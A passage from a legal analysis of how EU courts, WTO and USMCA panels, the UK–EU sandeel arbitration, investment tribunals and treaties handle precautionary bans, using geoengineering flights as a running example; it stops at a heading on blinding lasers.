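On 17 May 2018, the day it decided the Bayer case, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. In August 2013 the Commission had limited its use to greenhouses and to the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, that farmers harvest before the plants flower. According to *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the court's press release on both judgments, the Commission had imposed these limits without first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting. The court held that this omission breached the precautionary principle.

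A separate ban on selling and sowing seeds treated with fipronil survived because BASF had no right to sue. BASF did not sell treated seeds, so the ban did not affect it directly enough. For the same reason, Bayer could not challenge the ban on seeds treated with neonicotinoids. Syngenta did sell such seeds and could challenge the ban, but lost.

The Commission had done surprisingly little more for the neonicotinoids, and the companies complained that it had not carried out an impact assessment there either. The court replied that the 2000 guidance does not require a formal report or an exact calculation, since the effects of a precautionary measure are partly unknown by definition. The Commission does have to find out the likely good and bad effects, economic and otherwise, of acting and of not acting, and take them into account.

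The main proof that the Commission had done so was an internal note to the responsible commissioner, dated 21 January 2013. An annex summarised a study, commissioned by the companies, of how a ban would harm farmers, workers and the environment. Although the Commission also admitted in the note that it had no complete overview of the alternative products available to farmers, the court considered the note enough.

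The court was similarly undemanding about the risks the ban might create. The companies warned that farmers would switch to older insecticides that they would have to spray more heavily, which might harm bees more. The court accepted that some farmers would switch, but the companies' study had not examined the effect on bees, and member states could grant emergency permits of up to 120 days where farmers had no alternative. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting any damage to the environment or to farm output. The Commission could take the lack of reports to mean that there had been little or no damage, although Syngenta objected that damage would not be found if no one looked for it.

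Syngenta had a point, because four governments that report no damage may not have looked for it. The court's approach partly meets Sunstein's demand that regulators consider the risks of their precautions, because an institution that ignores those risks altogether will lose. But an institution that knows about them and gives them little weight will probably win. If the Union banned geoengineering flights, it would have to consider how the ban might affect a warming world, but a few pages on the subject might be enough.

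### Whether the courts review more than procedure

The EU courts upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions because EFSA, an independent agency, had found specific risks, the law set a strict standard for protecting bees, and the Commission had exempted some uses and documented that it had weighed the consequences. The Commission had also asked EFSA to assess fipronil, but it had not weighed the consequences of restricting it, and this procedural failure was the decisive difference between the two judgments.

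The remedy for such a failure is also procedural. According to the press release, the institution must fill any legal gap left by an annulment. The reason for the fipronil ruling would not have stopped the Commission from carrying out the missing assessment and then adopting the same restrictions again. The judgment helped BASF but did not establish that the restrictions were too severe.

The judges examine the substance of a ban, as when they tested the two explanations for the leaf-spraying ban and corrected Bayer's survey figure. But these checks rarely decide the case, because the company has to show a manifest error. In these cases, the court never annulled an EU institution's ban on the ground that a milder measure would have worked. A company has the best chance of winning if it can show that the institution left out a step.

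Legislators can make a ban easier to defend by raising the level of protection first. A 2009 regulation on pesticides, which took effect in 2011, required that bees' exposure to an ingredient be negligible or that the ingredient have no unacceptable effects on their colonies. Because this test was stricter, the Commission could argue that the data behind older insecticide approvals were no longer adequate, without having to prove that the insecticides were more dangerous than previously believed.

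The court also rejected Syngenta's argument that the Commission had breached the requirement of consistency. Six months after restricting the neonicotinoids, the Commission approved another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, without applying EFSA's new advice on bees. The court accepted the difference because the application for chlorantraniliprole fell under the older law and one example did not prove a general practice.

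More recent cases have not changed this picture much. In October 2023, the General Court dismissed a challenge by two manufacturers, Ascenza Agro and Industrias Afrasa, to the Commission's refusal in January 2020 to renew the approval of the pesticide chlorpyrifos-methyl (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses the action against the non-renewal of the approval*, 2023). In *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025), the Commission had extended the approval of the fungicide boscalid because the renewal procedure was running late, and the campaign group Pollinis accused it of being too lenient. That dispute concerned how long a product may stay on the market while regulators assess it, so it does not help determine how far a ban may go.

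### How consistently the Union applies precaution

Garnett and Parsons wanted to know whether EU lawmakers and judges follow the Commission's guidance and apply precaution consistently. Their database search also found 40 directives, 32 regulations and 41 decisions that used the term. From these and the judgments, they selected eight laws, three Council or Commission decisions, and four court cases. They chose these to illustrate different uses of the principle, so the sample was not random.

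They rated each case from weak to strong according to how severe the feared harm was, how much evidence the authorities required and how strict the resulting measure was. Of the eight laws, they rated three strong, three moderate and two weak. One of the strong ones was a 2001 directive that keeps genetically modified organisms off the market until they have passed field tests. Of the seven decisions and judgments, they rated five weak, one weak to moderate and one moderate to strong.

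Of the four court cases, the court applied precaution most strongly in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). It upheld the Commission's ban on exports of British beef, which was imposed because of BSE, or mad cow disease, when scientists suspected but had not proved that people could catch a fatal brain disease from it. In the other three cases, Denmark and the Netherlands failed to defend their limits on fortified foods, and Germany failed to get a stricter classification of mineral wool as a cancer risk.

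Garnett and Parsons conclude that the authorities demand less evidence when the threat to human health is severe. The judges may have accepted weaker evidence for the beef ban because so many lives were at stake, but they may also have done so because an EU institution had imposed it. The Commission was a party to all four court cases and won every one. These cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The study also left out challenges by companies, so it doesn't show how a manufacturer would fare.

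At least one of Garnett and Parsons's ratings looks wrong. They describe a December 2008 Council decision on antimicrobial washes for poultry carcasses as rejecting a ban, and rate it weak. But the Council had rejected a Commission proposal to allow the washes, which kept them out of use. A stronger rating would make the seven decisions and judgments look less consistent.

Syngenta paid for the study, which came out while the company was suing the Commission over the neonicotinoids. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* states that Syngenta insisted on complete academic freedom for the researchers. The study found that lawmakers apply precaution inconsistently, which suited the company, but Garnett and Parsons published their ratings, so readers can check them.

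Janssen and Van Asselt also found that European judges used the precautionary principle inconsistently. *Handling Uncertain Risks* (2017), which follows up their work, warns that the principle could become "an empty tool". Garnett and Parsons judged the courts more favourably than some earlier researchers did, probably, they think, because they chose different cases. They also found that decisions rarely include the full comparison of costs and benefits that the Commission's guidance recommends. If that is right, the Commission's omission in the fipronil case was not unusual, and other precautionary measures may be open to the same challenge.

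## How trade, fisheries and investment tribunals review precautionary bans

If a country outside the European Union banned geoengineering flights, a trade or investment tribunal might hear a challenge to the ban. Trade tribunals tend to review governments more strictly than the EU courts review the European Commission, because they check more closely whether the government assessed the risk and whether a milder measure would have worked.

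At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel, usually of three people, hears a complaint first. The Appellate Body heard appeals until 2019, when it had too few members to continue because the United States had blocked appointments. Most trade law on precaution comes from the Appellate Body's reports.

### The three trade tests

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) sets the strictest test. It covers measures against pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. Under Article 2.2, a state may apply such a measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health. The measure must be based on scientific principles, and the state may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment, and Article 5.6 forbids a measure that restricts trade more than the state's level of protection requires.

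The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers other compulsory product rules, such as a ban on aircraft carrying a certain kind of spraying equipment. Under Article 2.2, such a rule may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as protecting the environment. The agreement does not require a formal risk assessment, but a panel must consider what could happen if the state failed to meet its objective. The threat of a failed monsoon would therefore justify a greater restriction on trade than the threat of a haze.

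The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods and forbids most import bans, but Article XX(b) makes an exception for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The state must not apply these measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres was necessary, since waste tyres catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes breed. Brazil still lost, partly because it admitted retreaded tyres from its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc.

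The tyre report also makes it easier to show that a measure is suitable when its effects are uncertain. The Appellate Body recognised that some measures, including those against climate change, may take years to produce results. A government can therefore defend such a measure with sound projections, without proving that it has already worked.

A ban on imported geoengineering equipment would most likely fall under the GATT or the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The SPS cases would still be relevant, because they contain trade tribunals' fullest treatment of uncertain science.

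### The chosen level of protection and the alternative

Under all three tests, the government chooses its own level of protection, and the complaining state must name a reasonably available alternative that achieves that level and restricts trade less. Under the SPS Agreement, the alternative must be significantly less restrictive.

In the earlier drought example, licensing would therefore count as an alternative if the state had chosen to cut the risk by 80 per cent, but not if it had chosen to cut it by 95 per cent.

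A government cannot safely leave its level of protection vague and then announce a high one after a complaint. In a 1998 dispute over Australia's ban on fresh Canadian salmon, the Appellate Body said that a state must define its level clearly enough for a panel to apply, or the panel may infer it from the measure. Australia also lost because it admitted live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which were at least as likely as the salmon to bring in disease.

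An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, or if the state could not carry it out without prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulty. A small state with no inspectors could therefore argue that licensing flights is not a reasonably available alternative to banning them.

A ban is much harder to challenge on the ground that its burden is excessive for what it achieves. In GATT cases, panels weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to it and the measure's effect on trade. But they usually decide the case by comparing the measure with alternatives, and they disregard any alternative that gives less protection. A government is therefore in a strong position if it has good evidence of a danger, chooses a very high level of protection and can show that only a ban achieves it.

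### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

The SPS Agreement has a special rule for uncertain dangers. Under Article 5.7, a state may adopt a provisional measure without the usual evidence if it meets four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The state bases the measure on the pertinent information available, including information from international organisations and other countries' measures.
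- It seeks the additional information it needs to assess the risk more objectively.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Lang (2008) calls the provision an "exemption", following the Appellate Body's careful wording. It is the one merely permissive clause that Trouwborst found.

A state that fails any one of the four conditions loses the exemption. Japan once required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry or other fruit that fumigation killed codling moths. In 1999 the Appellate Body held that Japan had not sought the information needed to tell whether variety made a difference, and had not reviewed the rule in almost four years, although the information was fairly easy to collect. The reasonable period for review depends on how difficult the research is, so a state studying the monsoon would probably have longer.

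Article 5.7 suits a moratorium with research under way much better than an outright prohibition. An obvious way for the complaining state to challenge a measure under the article is to ask what the government has done to find out more since imposing it.

### Hormones in beef

The European Community banned the sale of meat from cattle treated with any of six growth-promoting hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers commonly used the hormones, complained to the WTO. The Community defended its ban partly by arguing that precaution was customary international law, or at least a general principle of law.

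In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body said it was "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether the precautionary principle was a principle of general or customary international law. It found that Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement reflected the principle, but that the principle did not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. The European Communities had not invoked Article 5.7 because they did not regard their ban as provisional.

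The Appellate Body said that a responsible government may act on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists, and that governments commonly act cautiously when they fear irreversible damage. The ban needed only a rational relationship to a risk assessment, but the Community's studies dealt with the cancer risk from hormones in general and did not examine residues in meat from animals treated for growth.

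One scientist told the panel that about one woman in a million might get breast cancer from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because it did not come from the scientist's own research on hormone residues in such meat. The Community had submitted no risk assessment for one of the six hormones.

The Community also feared that farmers would give the animals too high a dose of hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that a government may take misuse into account, but the Community had not assessed how likely misuse was or what effects it would have. The General Court was more lenient about misuse in the Bayer case.

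The Community kept its ban and accepted trade sanctions. After further studies, it banned one hormone permanently in 2003 and the other five provisionally. When the dispute returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, the result was more favourable to precaution. The Appellate Body held that evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient if new research casts doubt on the earlier conclusions. A state can also rely on Article 5.7 when an international safety standard already exists, if it has chosen a higher level of protection. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the new bans were lawful.

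### Fire blight and apples

Fire blight is a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees. Japan, which said it had never had a confirmed outbreak, kept out American apples unless they met a long list of conditions. The apples had to come from blight-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone, inspectors had to check the orchards three times a year, and packers had to disinfect the fruit with chlorine.

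In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the panel called Japan's restrictions on apple imports "clearly disproportionate" to the risk, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding that Japan lacked sufficient evidence. The panel's experts thought it very unlikely that ripe apples without symptoms could carry fire blight into Japan. Japan replied that exporters might ship infected apples by mistake, but it had no good evidence for the last step, the spread of the bacteria from a discarded apple to a living tree.

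The panel found the measure disproportionate because it did not match the scientific evidence. It did not weigh the American growers' losses against the value of Japan's orchards. Japan later loosened the conditions slightly, but a second panel found in 2005 that admitting only ripe, symptom-free apples would have given Japan the protection it wanted.

Japan also invoked Article 5.7, but failed because scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientific uncertainty alone is not enough, since some uncertainty remains even about well-studied dangers. This distinction favours precaution against new technologies. A state with only a few conflicting models of how geoengineering would affect the monsoon could more easily show that its evidence is insufficient than Japan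 could.

### Mexico's genetically engineered corn

The same requirement for a risk assessment decided a more recent dispute under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). According to *United States Prevailed in USMCA Dispute Against Mexico on Genetically Modified Corn*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Mexico issued a decree in February 2023 that banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of all other food and animal feed.

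In *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024), a USMCA panel found that Mexico had not based its measures on international standards or on an appropriate risk assessment. Mexico had argued that safety studies from elsewhere did not reflect the fact that Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, which is a good reason to carry out a new assessment. The United States won all seven of its claims, including that the measures restricted trade more than necessary for Mexico's level of protection.

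The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment. Opportimes reported that Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but promised to respect it. In February 2025, Mexico declared the disputed measures ineffective. American growers had much to lose because the United States exported $5.6 billion of corn to Mexico in 2024, according to the US trade office's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

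Some lawyers think trade law relies too heavily on science. Islam (2021), in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, objects that the agreement treats scientific evidence as conclusive despite its limits. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the Appellate Body's approach, arguing that it mostly accounts for these limits. But it warns that the tests for sufficient evidence and for an appropriate risk assessment may weaken a state's right to choose its level of protection.

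The hormone case supports that warning. The Community was free to decide that it would accept no added cancer risk from growth hormones, but it could not justify its ban without studies specific to the meat. The corn case supports the warning less, because Mexico could have commissioned an assessment of its own population's diet before issuing the decree.

### France's asbestos ban

France banned asbestos from January 1997, with temporary exceptions for a few products that had no safe substitute. Canada, which exported the most common kind, chrysotile, argued that workers could handle it safely under "controlled use", meaning protective equipment and strict working methods.

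In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos, finding that controlled use would not achieve France's aim of halting the spread of asbestos-related disease. The evidence suggested that some risk remained even where workers followed the rules. The effectiveness of controls was especially doubtful in the building trades and among people doing home repairs, who may cut into asbestos without knowing it is there.

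The Appellate Body also said that France did not have to quantify the risk or follow majority scientific opinion. When Canada objected that the substitute fibres might be dangerous too, the Appellate Body replied that a state may replace a very dangerous product with a less dangerous one.

In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body let France reject the milder measure of controlled use because it gave too little protection against a proven danger. International health bodies had recognised since 1977 that asbestos causes cancer. A state that banned geoengineering flights would want to cite the case against licensed trials, which resemble controlled use, but France did not need precaution to show that there was a danger.

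### The closure of the sandeel fishery

The most detailed recent ruling on a precautionary ban concerns fishing for sandeels, a small fish. Seabirds, seals and larger fish in the North Sea eat sandeels, and Danish factories turn them into fishmeal and oil. On 26 March 2024 the United Kingdom closed English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, and Scotland closed all Scottish waters. The closures applied to every vessel, but the EU held about 97 per cent of the North Sea quota.

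The EU challenged the closures under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which governs its post-Brexit relations with the United Kingdom. Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* notes that this was the first case under the agreement's dispute rules. Three arbitrators decided it in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025).

Under the agreement, each side may decide on fishing measures in its own waters, but it must base them on the "best available scientific advice" and have regard to several principles, including precaution and the application of proportionate, non-discriminatory measures. An annex gave each side's vessels full access to the other's waters until 30 June 2026, to provide stability after Brexit.

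Both sides accepted that the United Kingdom could choose a high level of environmental protection, and the arbitrators said setting that level was not their role. They treated the closures as two decisions because two governments had made them on different advice. The United Kingdom was responsible for both, but neither government could rely on the other's research or reasons.

### How the arbitrators handled the science

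The arbitrators considered the scientific dispute separately from proportionality. On the science, they asked whether the advice was objective, transparent, evidence-based and methodologically rigorous, and whether it had a rational or objective relationship to the closure. They did not try to settle which scientists were right.

"Best available" covered advice that a government could reasonably have obtained as well as advice it already had. A challenger could win by pointing to better advice, or by showing that the advice the government relied on was too flawed to be the best available. The second route did not require a rival study.

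The EU concentrated on a computer model of the North Sea food web, which English officials had used to predict that closing all UK waters could increase the total weight of seabirds by 7 per cent in about ten years. The arbitrators agreed that this figure was probably too high because the data on fishing had weaknesses. A different assumption about how heavily boats fished in UK waters gave a lower estimate of 4 per cent. The model also did not show where the predators fed.

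The EU said that an existing add-on could have supplied this detail, but did not prove that the necessary data were available. The arbitrators concluded that the model still counted as scientific advice despite its flaws. Any ecosystem model has flaws, and the English officials had also reviewed the published research. Scotland had relied on its own review of the research, which the EU accepted as good science.

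The EU also argued that the closures covered too large an area. It said the research showed benefits mainly for kittiwakes feeding chicks, which cannot fly far to find other sandeels. The arbitrators read the advice more broadly, because it also described possible benefits for other seabirds, marine mammals and the sandeels themselves. They therefore rejected the EU's scientific claim against both closures.

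Precaution played a limited part in this result. Ministers in both governments had relied on it when they acted on uncertain predictions, and the arbitrators accepted that it applies where scientific information is uncertain or inadequate. The United Kingdom also wanted to use it as a fallback if the arbitrators found the scientific advice inadequate, but conceded that a government could not do this in good faith after deciding not to seek readily available information. The arbitrators did not need to rule on the fallback because they had found the advice good enough.

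### Why the English closure fell and the Scottish one stood

The duty to "have regard to" proportionality is weaker than a duty to adopt only proportionate measures. The United Kingdom argued that the duty concerned only process, so ministers could consider proportionality and then adopt a disproportionate measure. The EU argued that the principle had to shape the outcome. The arbitrators took a middle position, under which a government must engage seriously with what the principle implies for its measure but may still have reasons to depart from it.

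The two sides agreed that the closures were suitable. The arbitrators found the WTO's necessity test of little help and treated checking for milder alternatives as a useful tool, not a requirement. Most of their analysis therefore concerned weighing the benefits against the harm, which rarely decides a WTO case. They said that the benefits did not have to exceed the harm and that the two might not be measurable on the same scale, but that a closure became more doubtful the further its harm exceeded its benefits.

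The United Kingdom wanted the arbitrators to intervene only if the costs were out of all proportion to the benefits. The arbitrators refused either to defer completely or to remake the decision. They asked whether it had overlooked something so important that the omission distorted the weighing of costs and benefits.

The arbitrators found such a failure in the English decision. Officials had estimated that EU vessels earned £41.2 million a year from the sandeels at stake, and had mentioned the effect on Danish factories. They had also considered whether the boats could fish elsewhere or catch other species. The arbitrators thought that officials had probably overestimated the benefits and might have underestimated the costs, but that neither error was serious enough to rule against the closure.

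The decisive omission from the English decision papers was the EU's right of access until June 2026. The papers stated that the closure would not breach any access obligations, but they did not mention the annex or the period of stability, or explain why the closure was too urgent to wait until that period ended. Counting the fishing industry's lost income did not make up for ignoring the right. The arbitrators distinguished financial losses from the loss of a treaty right, because both sides benefit when they can rely on what they agreed.

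The Scottish papers did discuss the right of full access and the end of the adjustment period. They also cited bird flu, which had killed large numbers of some seabird species in 2022, as a reason for urgency. Officials compared a full closure with doing nothing, closing only one management area, closing for part of the year and asking the industry to stop fishing voluntarily. They estimated the cost to EU vessels at £3.1 million to £4.0 million a year and concluded that it did not outweigh the expected benefits. The arbitrators found that Scotland had weighed the relevant factors, and its closure stood.

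On these figures, the English closure cost EU vessels at least ten times as much as the Scottish one, but the arbitrators did not rely on that difference in reaching different results. The English closure might well have survived at the same cost if the English papers had contained a serious discussion of the access right and the need for urgency.

The arbitrators held that the government had failed to have regard to the principle of applying a proportionate measure when it closed English waters to sandeel fishing. Because of this failure, the closure also breached the EU's right of access. The arbitrators did not decide that a full closure was excessive, although the BBC's *Sandeel fishing ban to remain in place* reported that the ban breached the agreement because it was "disproportionate". They rejected the claim of discrimination because the heavier effect on EU vessels came from the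 quota shares that both sides had agreed.

English officials consulted on two partial closures and feared that boats would fish harder in the waters left open. After the consultation, the government did not consider whether any partial closure might achieve its aims. The EU proposed closing only the areas where chick-rearing seabirds feed, but the arbitrators said they could not assess this alternative, particularly because the EU had not defined it well enough. A company that wants a tribunal to prefer licensed geoengineering trials should therefore specify the size of the trials, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping them.

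### The same closure, decided again

The arbitrators required the United Kingdom to comply but did not order it to reopen the fishery. In its *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, the UK Government described the fault as a "procedural error" and said it had no legal obligation to reverse the closure. Officials then reassessed whether the closure was proportionate.

The advice that the UK Government (2025) received on 13 May considered the right of access at length. It called the closure urgent because of continuing bird flu, the poor condition of seabird populations and the expected effects of climate change. It put the worst-case loss for EU vessels at about £30 million a year in revenue and their average net profit margin at 12.6 per cent. That suggests a loss of about £3.8 million a year in profit, though the loss could be larger because idle boats still have fixed costs.

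Officials also considered reopening the fishery until July 2026, but rejected this because delay could further weaken the seabird populations. They rejected a partial closure because it would protect less, might cover almost the same area and would be harder to enforce. But they admitted that assessing a partial closure properly would take significant additional research, time and money. The government therefore rejected this option, the main alternative, partly because it had not studied it and considered such a study disproportionate.

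On 19 May, three weeks after the ruling, the government decided to keep English waters closed and agreed with the EU on a further 12 years of mutual access to fishing waters, from July 2026 to June 2038. The agreement complicated the timing argument, because a permanent closure would now affect the EU's access for much longer. In a second round of advice, dated 17 June (UK Government, 2025), officials concluded that the agreement did not change the result, because the reasons against waiting until 2026 applied even more strongly to waiting until 2038. They did no new economic assessment for the longer period.

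As in the fipronil case, the challenger won because of an omission the government could correct. The duty to consider proportionality still has some value, because the government had to publish its reasons for overriding a treaty right and others can now criticise them. But it gives limited protection against a government that has already decided what to do.

### Claims for compensation

Investment tribunals usually award money instead of striking down a ban, and they have often been lenient towards environmental regulators. In *Chemtura v Canada* (2010), an American manufacturer sought compensation after Canada ended the use of lindane, an insecticide used on canola seed. The tribunal rejected the claim, holding that Canada had acted within its regulatory powers in response to growing awareness of lindane's dangers. It also declined to second-guess the science of a specialised agency. In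 *Lone Pine v Canada* (2022), the tribunal rejected a company's claim over a Quebec law that cancelled oil and gas licences under the St Lawrence River without compensation. It accepted that protecting the river was a legitimate purpose and that the law was not an expropriation requiring payment. In *Eco Oro v Colombia* (2021), however, the majority found that the government had treated a company unfairly through years of inconsistent decisions about the boundaries of a high-altitude wetland, although the tribunal accepted the mining restrictions there as a genuine environmental measure. The tribunal later awarded the company no damages. A geoengineering company would therefore have a better claim against a state that encouraged its investment and then repeatedly changed its position than against one that followed a consistent scientific review.

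### The main cases compared

Only the asbestos ban was upheld after a direct comparison with a milder measure. Tribunals decided the other cases mainly on the evidence, on what the government had considered, or by deferring to the regulator.

| Measure | Evidence | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ban on hormone-treated beef | General studies of cancer risk, none specific to residues in the meat | Not decisive | Fell in 1998 for lack of a proper risk assessment |
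| French ban on asbestos | Well-established proof that asbestos causes cancer | Controlled use, which would not halt the disease | Stood in 2001 |
| Japanese restrictions on American apples | Long research showing a negligible risk from ripe, healthy fruit | Admitting only ripe, symptom-free apples, which a later panel found sufficient | Fell in 2003 |
| Mexican measures against genetically engineered corn | No appropriate risk assessment | The measures restricted trade more than Mexico's level of protection required | Fell in 2024 |
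| Closure of English waters to sandeel fishing | Imperfect model and research review, accepted as the best available advice | Partial closure, which the EU did not define well enough | Fell in 2025 because the government ignored the EU's access right; the government then renewed the closure |
| Closure of Scottish waters to sandeel fishing | Research review, accepted as the best available advice | Partial, seasonal and voluntary closures, which officials had considered | Stood in 2025 |
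| Canadian phase-out of lindane | Review by a specialised agency | The tribunal did not second-guess the agency | No compensation in 2010 |
| Quebec's cancellation of licences under the St Lawrence | Environmental concerns about drilling under the river | Not decisive | No compensation in 2022 |

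## Bans agreed by treaty, and the time limits and exceptions they carry

In most of the cases so far, a government or the European Union imposed a restriction on people who had not agreed to it, and a court or tribunal checked whether the restriction went too far. States can avoid most of this review by agreeing on a ban. If 80 countries signed a treaty against geoengineering flights, none of them could complain that the ban was stricter than necessary, because each would have accepted it. The countries would not have to show that licensed trials were too risky, or even that the flights were dangerous. A treaty against an AI capability would have the same advantage.

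A treaty that imposes a ban could be void because of its content only if it conflicted with a peremptory norm. Peremptory norms are the few rules so fundamental that states cannot agree to set them aside. They include the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, but not proportionality.

### Where review returns

Consent protects a ban only against the states that gave it. If the geoengineering company moved its aircraft to a country that had not joined the treaty, the 80 parties could not hold that country to the ban without its express agreement. Sulyok notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires this agreement. Without it, the country would be bound only by its duty of prevention under customary law. If the 80 parties stopped buying the country's goods in response, it could bring a trade complaint, and they would have to defend the restriction under the usual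 tests. In 2006, a WTO panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol in a dispute over European delays in approving genetically modified crops because the complaining countries were not parties to the protocol.

Courts can also review a treaty ban when a state carries it out at home. Treaties usually leave each party to pass its own laws, and the people affected can challenge those laws in domestic or regional courts. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled a European Union regulation that froze a Saudi businessman's assets to carry out UN Security Council decisions. The court held that the regulation's origin did not exempt it from review for compliance with fundamental rights. The geoengineering company could use the same argument against a national law that grounded its aircraft, but that law would probably be harder to defeat than a unilateral ban, because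 an agreement among 80 governments is good evidence that the ban has a legitimate aim.

Governments cannot sign away their people's human rights in a treaty. This matters most when a ban stops scientists from doing research.

### Driftnets on the high seas

In the late 1980s more than a thousand fishing vessels were using large driftnets, some of them over 48 kilometres long. These nets hang upright in the water and entangle seabirds, marine mammals and unwanted fish as well as the intended catch. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989) recommended moratoria on such fishing by 30 June 1992. It did not cover the small nets that coastal communities traditionally use.

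The 1989 resolution allowed a region to avoid the moratorium, or have it lifted, if effective conservation measures prevented "unacceptable impact" there. The states with an interest in the region's fish had to base these measures on a joint, "statistically sound" analysis. The Assembly also asked fishing states to share their data, and recommended a review of the science by 30 June 1991, a year before the moratoria were due to start.

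The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991) called on states to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and to stop it on the high seas by the end of that year. The Assembly accepted that this would harm fishing communities. It noted that some governments had reviewed the data and could not conclude that the nets were harmless. It also noted that the evidence "has not demonstrated that the impact can be fully prevented".

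This reasoning put the burden on the fishing states and raised the standard they had to meet. A fleet whose nets killed a few dolphins a year might have satisfied the 1989 condition, but it could not have shown that it fully prevented the harm. The 1991 resolution has no end date and no condition of its own for lifting the ban. But it calls on states to implement the 1989 resolution, so a fishing state could argue that the older condition still applied. Without that condition, the measure would be an outright prohibition, though it is called a moratorium.

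UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the moratorium on large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing rests on political agreement. But the Assembly adopted the 1991 resolution without a vote, meaning no state voted against it. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 53/33 on Large-scale Pelagic Drift-net Fishing* (1998) reaffirmed the moratorium seven years later.

### Geoengineering and small-scale research

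In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on guidance about geoengineering, which the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces. Under this guidance, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" to justify it and governments have properly considered the risks. The guidance covers large-scale technologies that reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth or take carbon out of the air.

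The parties only "invite" governments to consider the 2010 guidance, according to their own circumstances and priorities. Their 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients to the sea so that algae absorb carbon, used a stronger verb. As quoted by ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, it "requests" parties to ensure that fertilisation does not take place until there is both adequate science and a global system of control. The 2010 guidance applies "in the absence of" such a system. Read literally, it would stop applying once the system existed, even if the science was still incomplete.

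The guidance exempts small-scale scientific studies in a controlled setting, but only if the researchers need specific data and the environmental effects are thoroughly assessed beforehand. The study must also respect the Convention's rule that a state's activities should not damage the environment beyond its borders.

ETC Group (2010) argued that computer modelling would meet these conditions but that almost no open-air trial could. Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, considers that the smallest experiments generally fall outside the moratorium. Both readings can be right, because the guidance covers only activities that may affect biodiversity. A balloon that releases a kilogram of particles may therefore not need the exception. A trial large enough to affect rainfall would need it but would probably not qualify, since it would hardly be small or controlled.

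The parties have repeated this guidance, but monitoring it has been harder. In 2012 they invited governments to report what they had done to follow it. Only Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia replied to the two requests that followed, and in a later decision, available in the InforMEA database of environmental treaties, the parties noted that "very few Parties" had responded. At the 2024 talks, according to Third World Network, Pacific island states proposed reaffirming the decisions that make up this "de facto moratorium". That December, Sulyok reports, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers went further and recommended a moratorium across the European Union on deploying solar geoengineering and on large outdoor experiments.

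### Dumping waste at sea

Many treaties list what states may not do. The London Protocol of 1996 lists what they may allow. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016), parties must prohibit all dumping at sea except for seven kinds of material:

- dredged material
- sewage sludge
- fish waste
- ships, platforms and other structures
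- inert geological material, such as rock
- natural organic material
- bulky items such as steel and concrete, from places like small islands with no other practicable way to get rid of them

A company therefore cannot dump a new kind of waste until the parties add it to the list, even if there is no evidence that it is harmful. In 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed.

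Even material on the list needs a permit. The applicant must describe the waste and consider other ways of dealing with it. The authority must refuse the permit if the description is too poor for a proper assessment, or if someone could re-use, recycle or treat the waste without undue risks or "disproportionate costs". The parties thus wrote a form of proportionality into each permit decision. The Protocol has no ordinary permit route for burning waste at sea, but in an emergency a party may permit burning or otherwise forbidden dumping if there is no other feasible solution.

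Every 25 years, counting from February 1994, the parties to the Protocol must complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except the high-level kind and review the ban on dumping it. The first study was due by February 2019. Even if a study found the waste harmless, the ban would continue unless two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to change it.

A state that has been a party to the Protocol for two years can withdraw by giving a year's notice. A party can also reject a change to the list by objecting within 100 days. It may adopt stricter rules than the Protocol requires, but only "in accordance with international law". If it refused goods from countries that dump sewage sludge, for example, those countries could challenge the measure, which they had not accepted.

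### Blinding lasers

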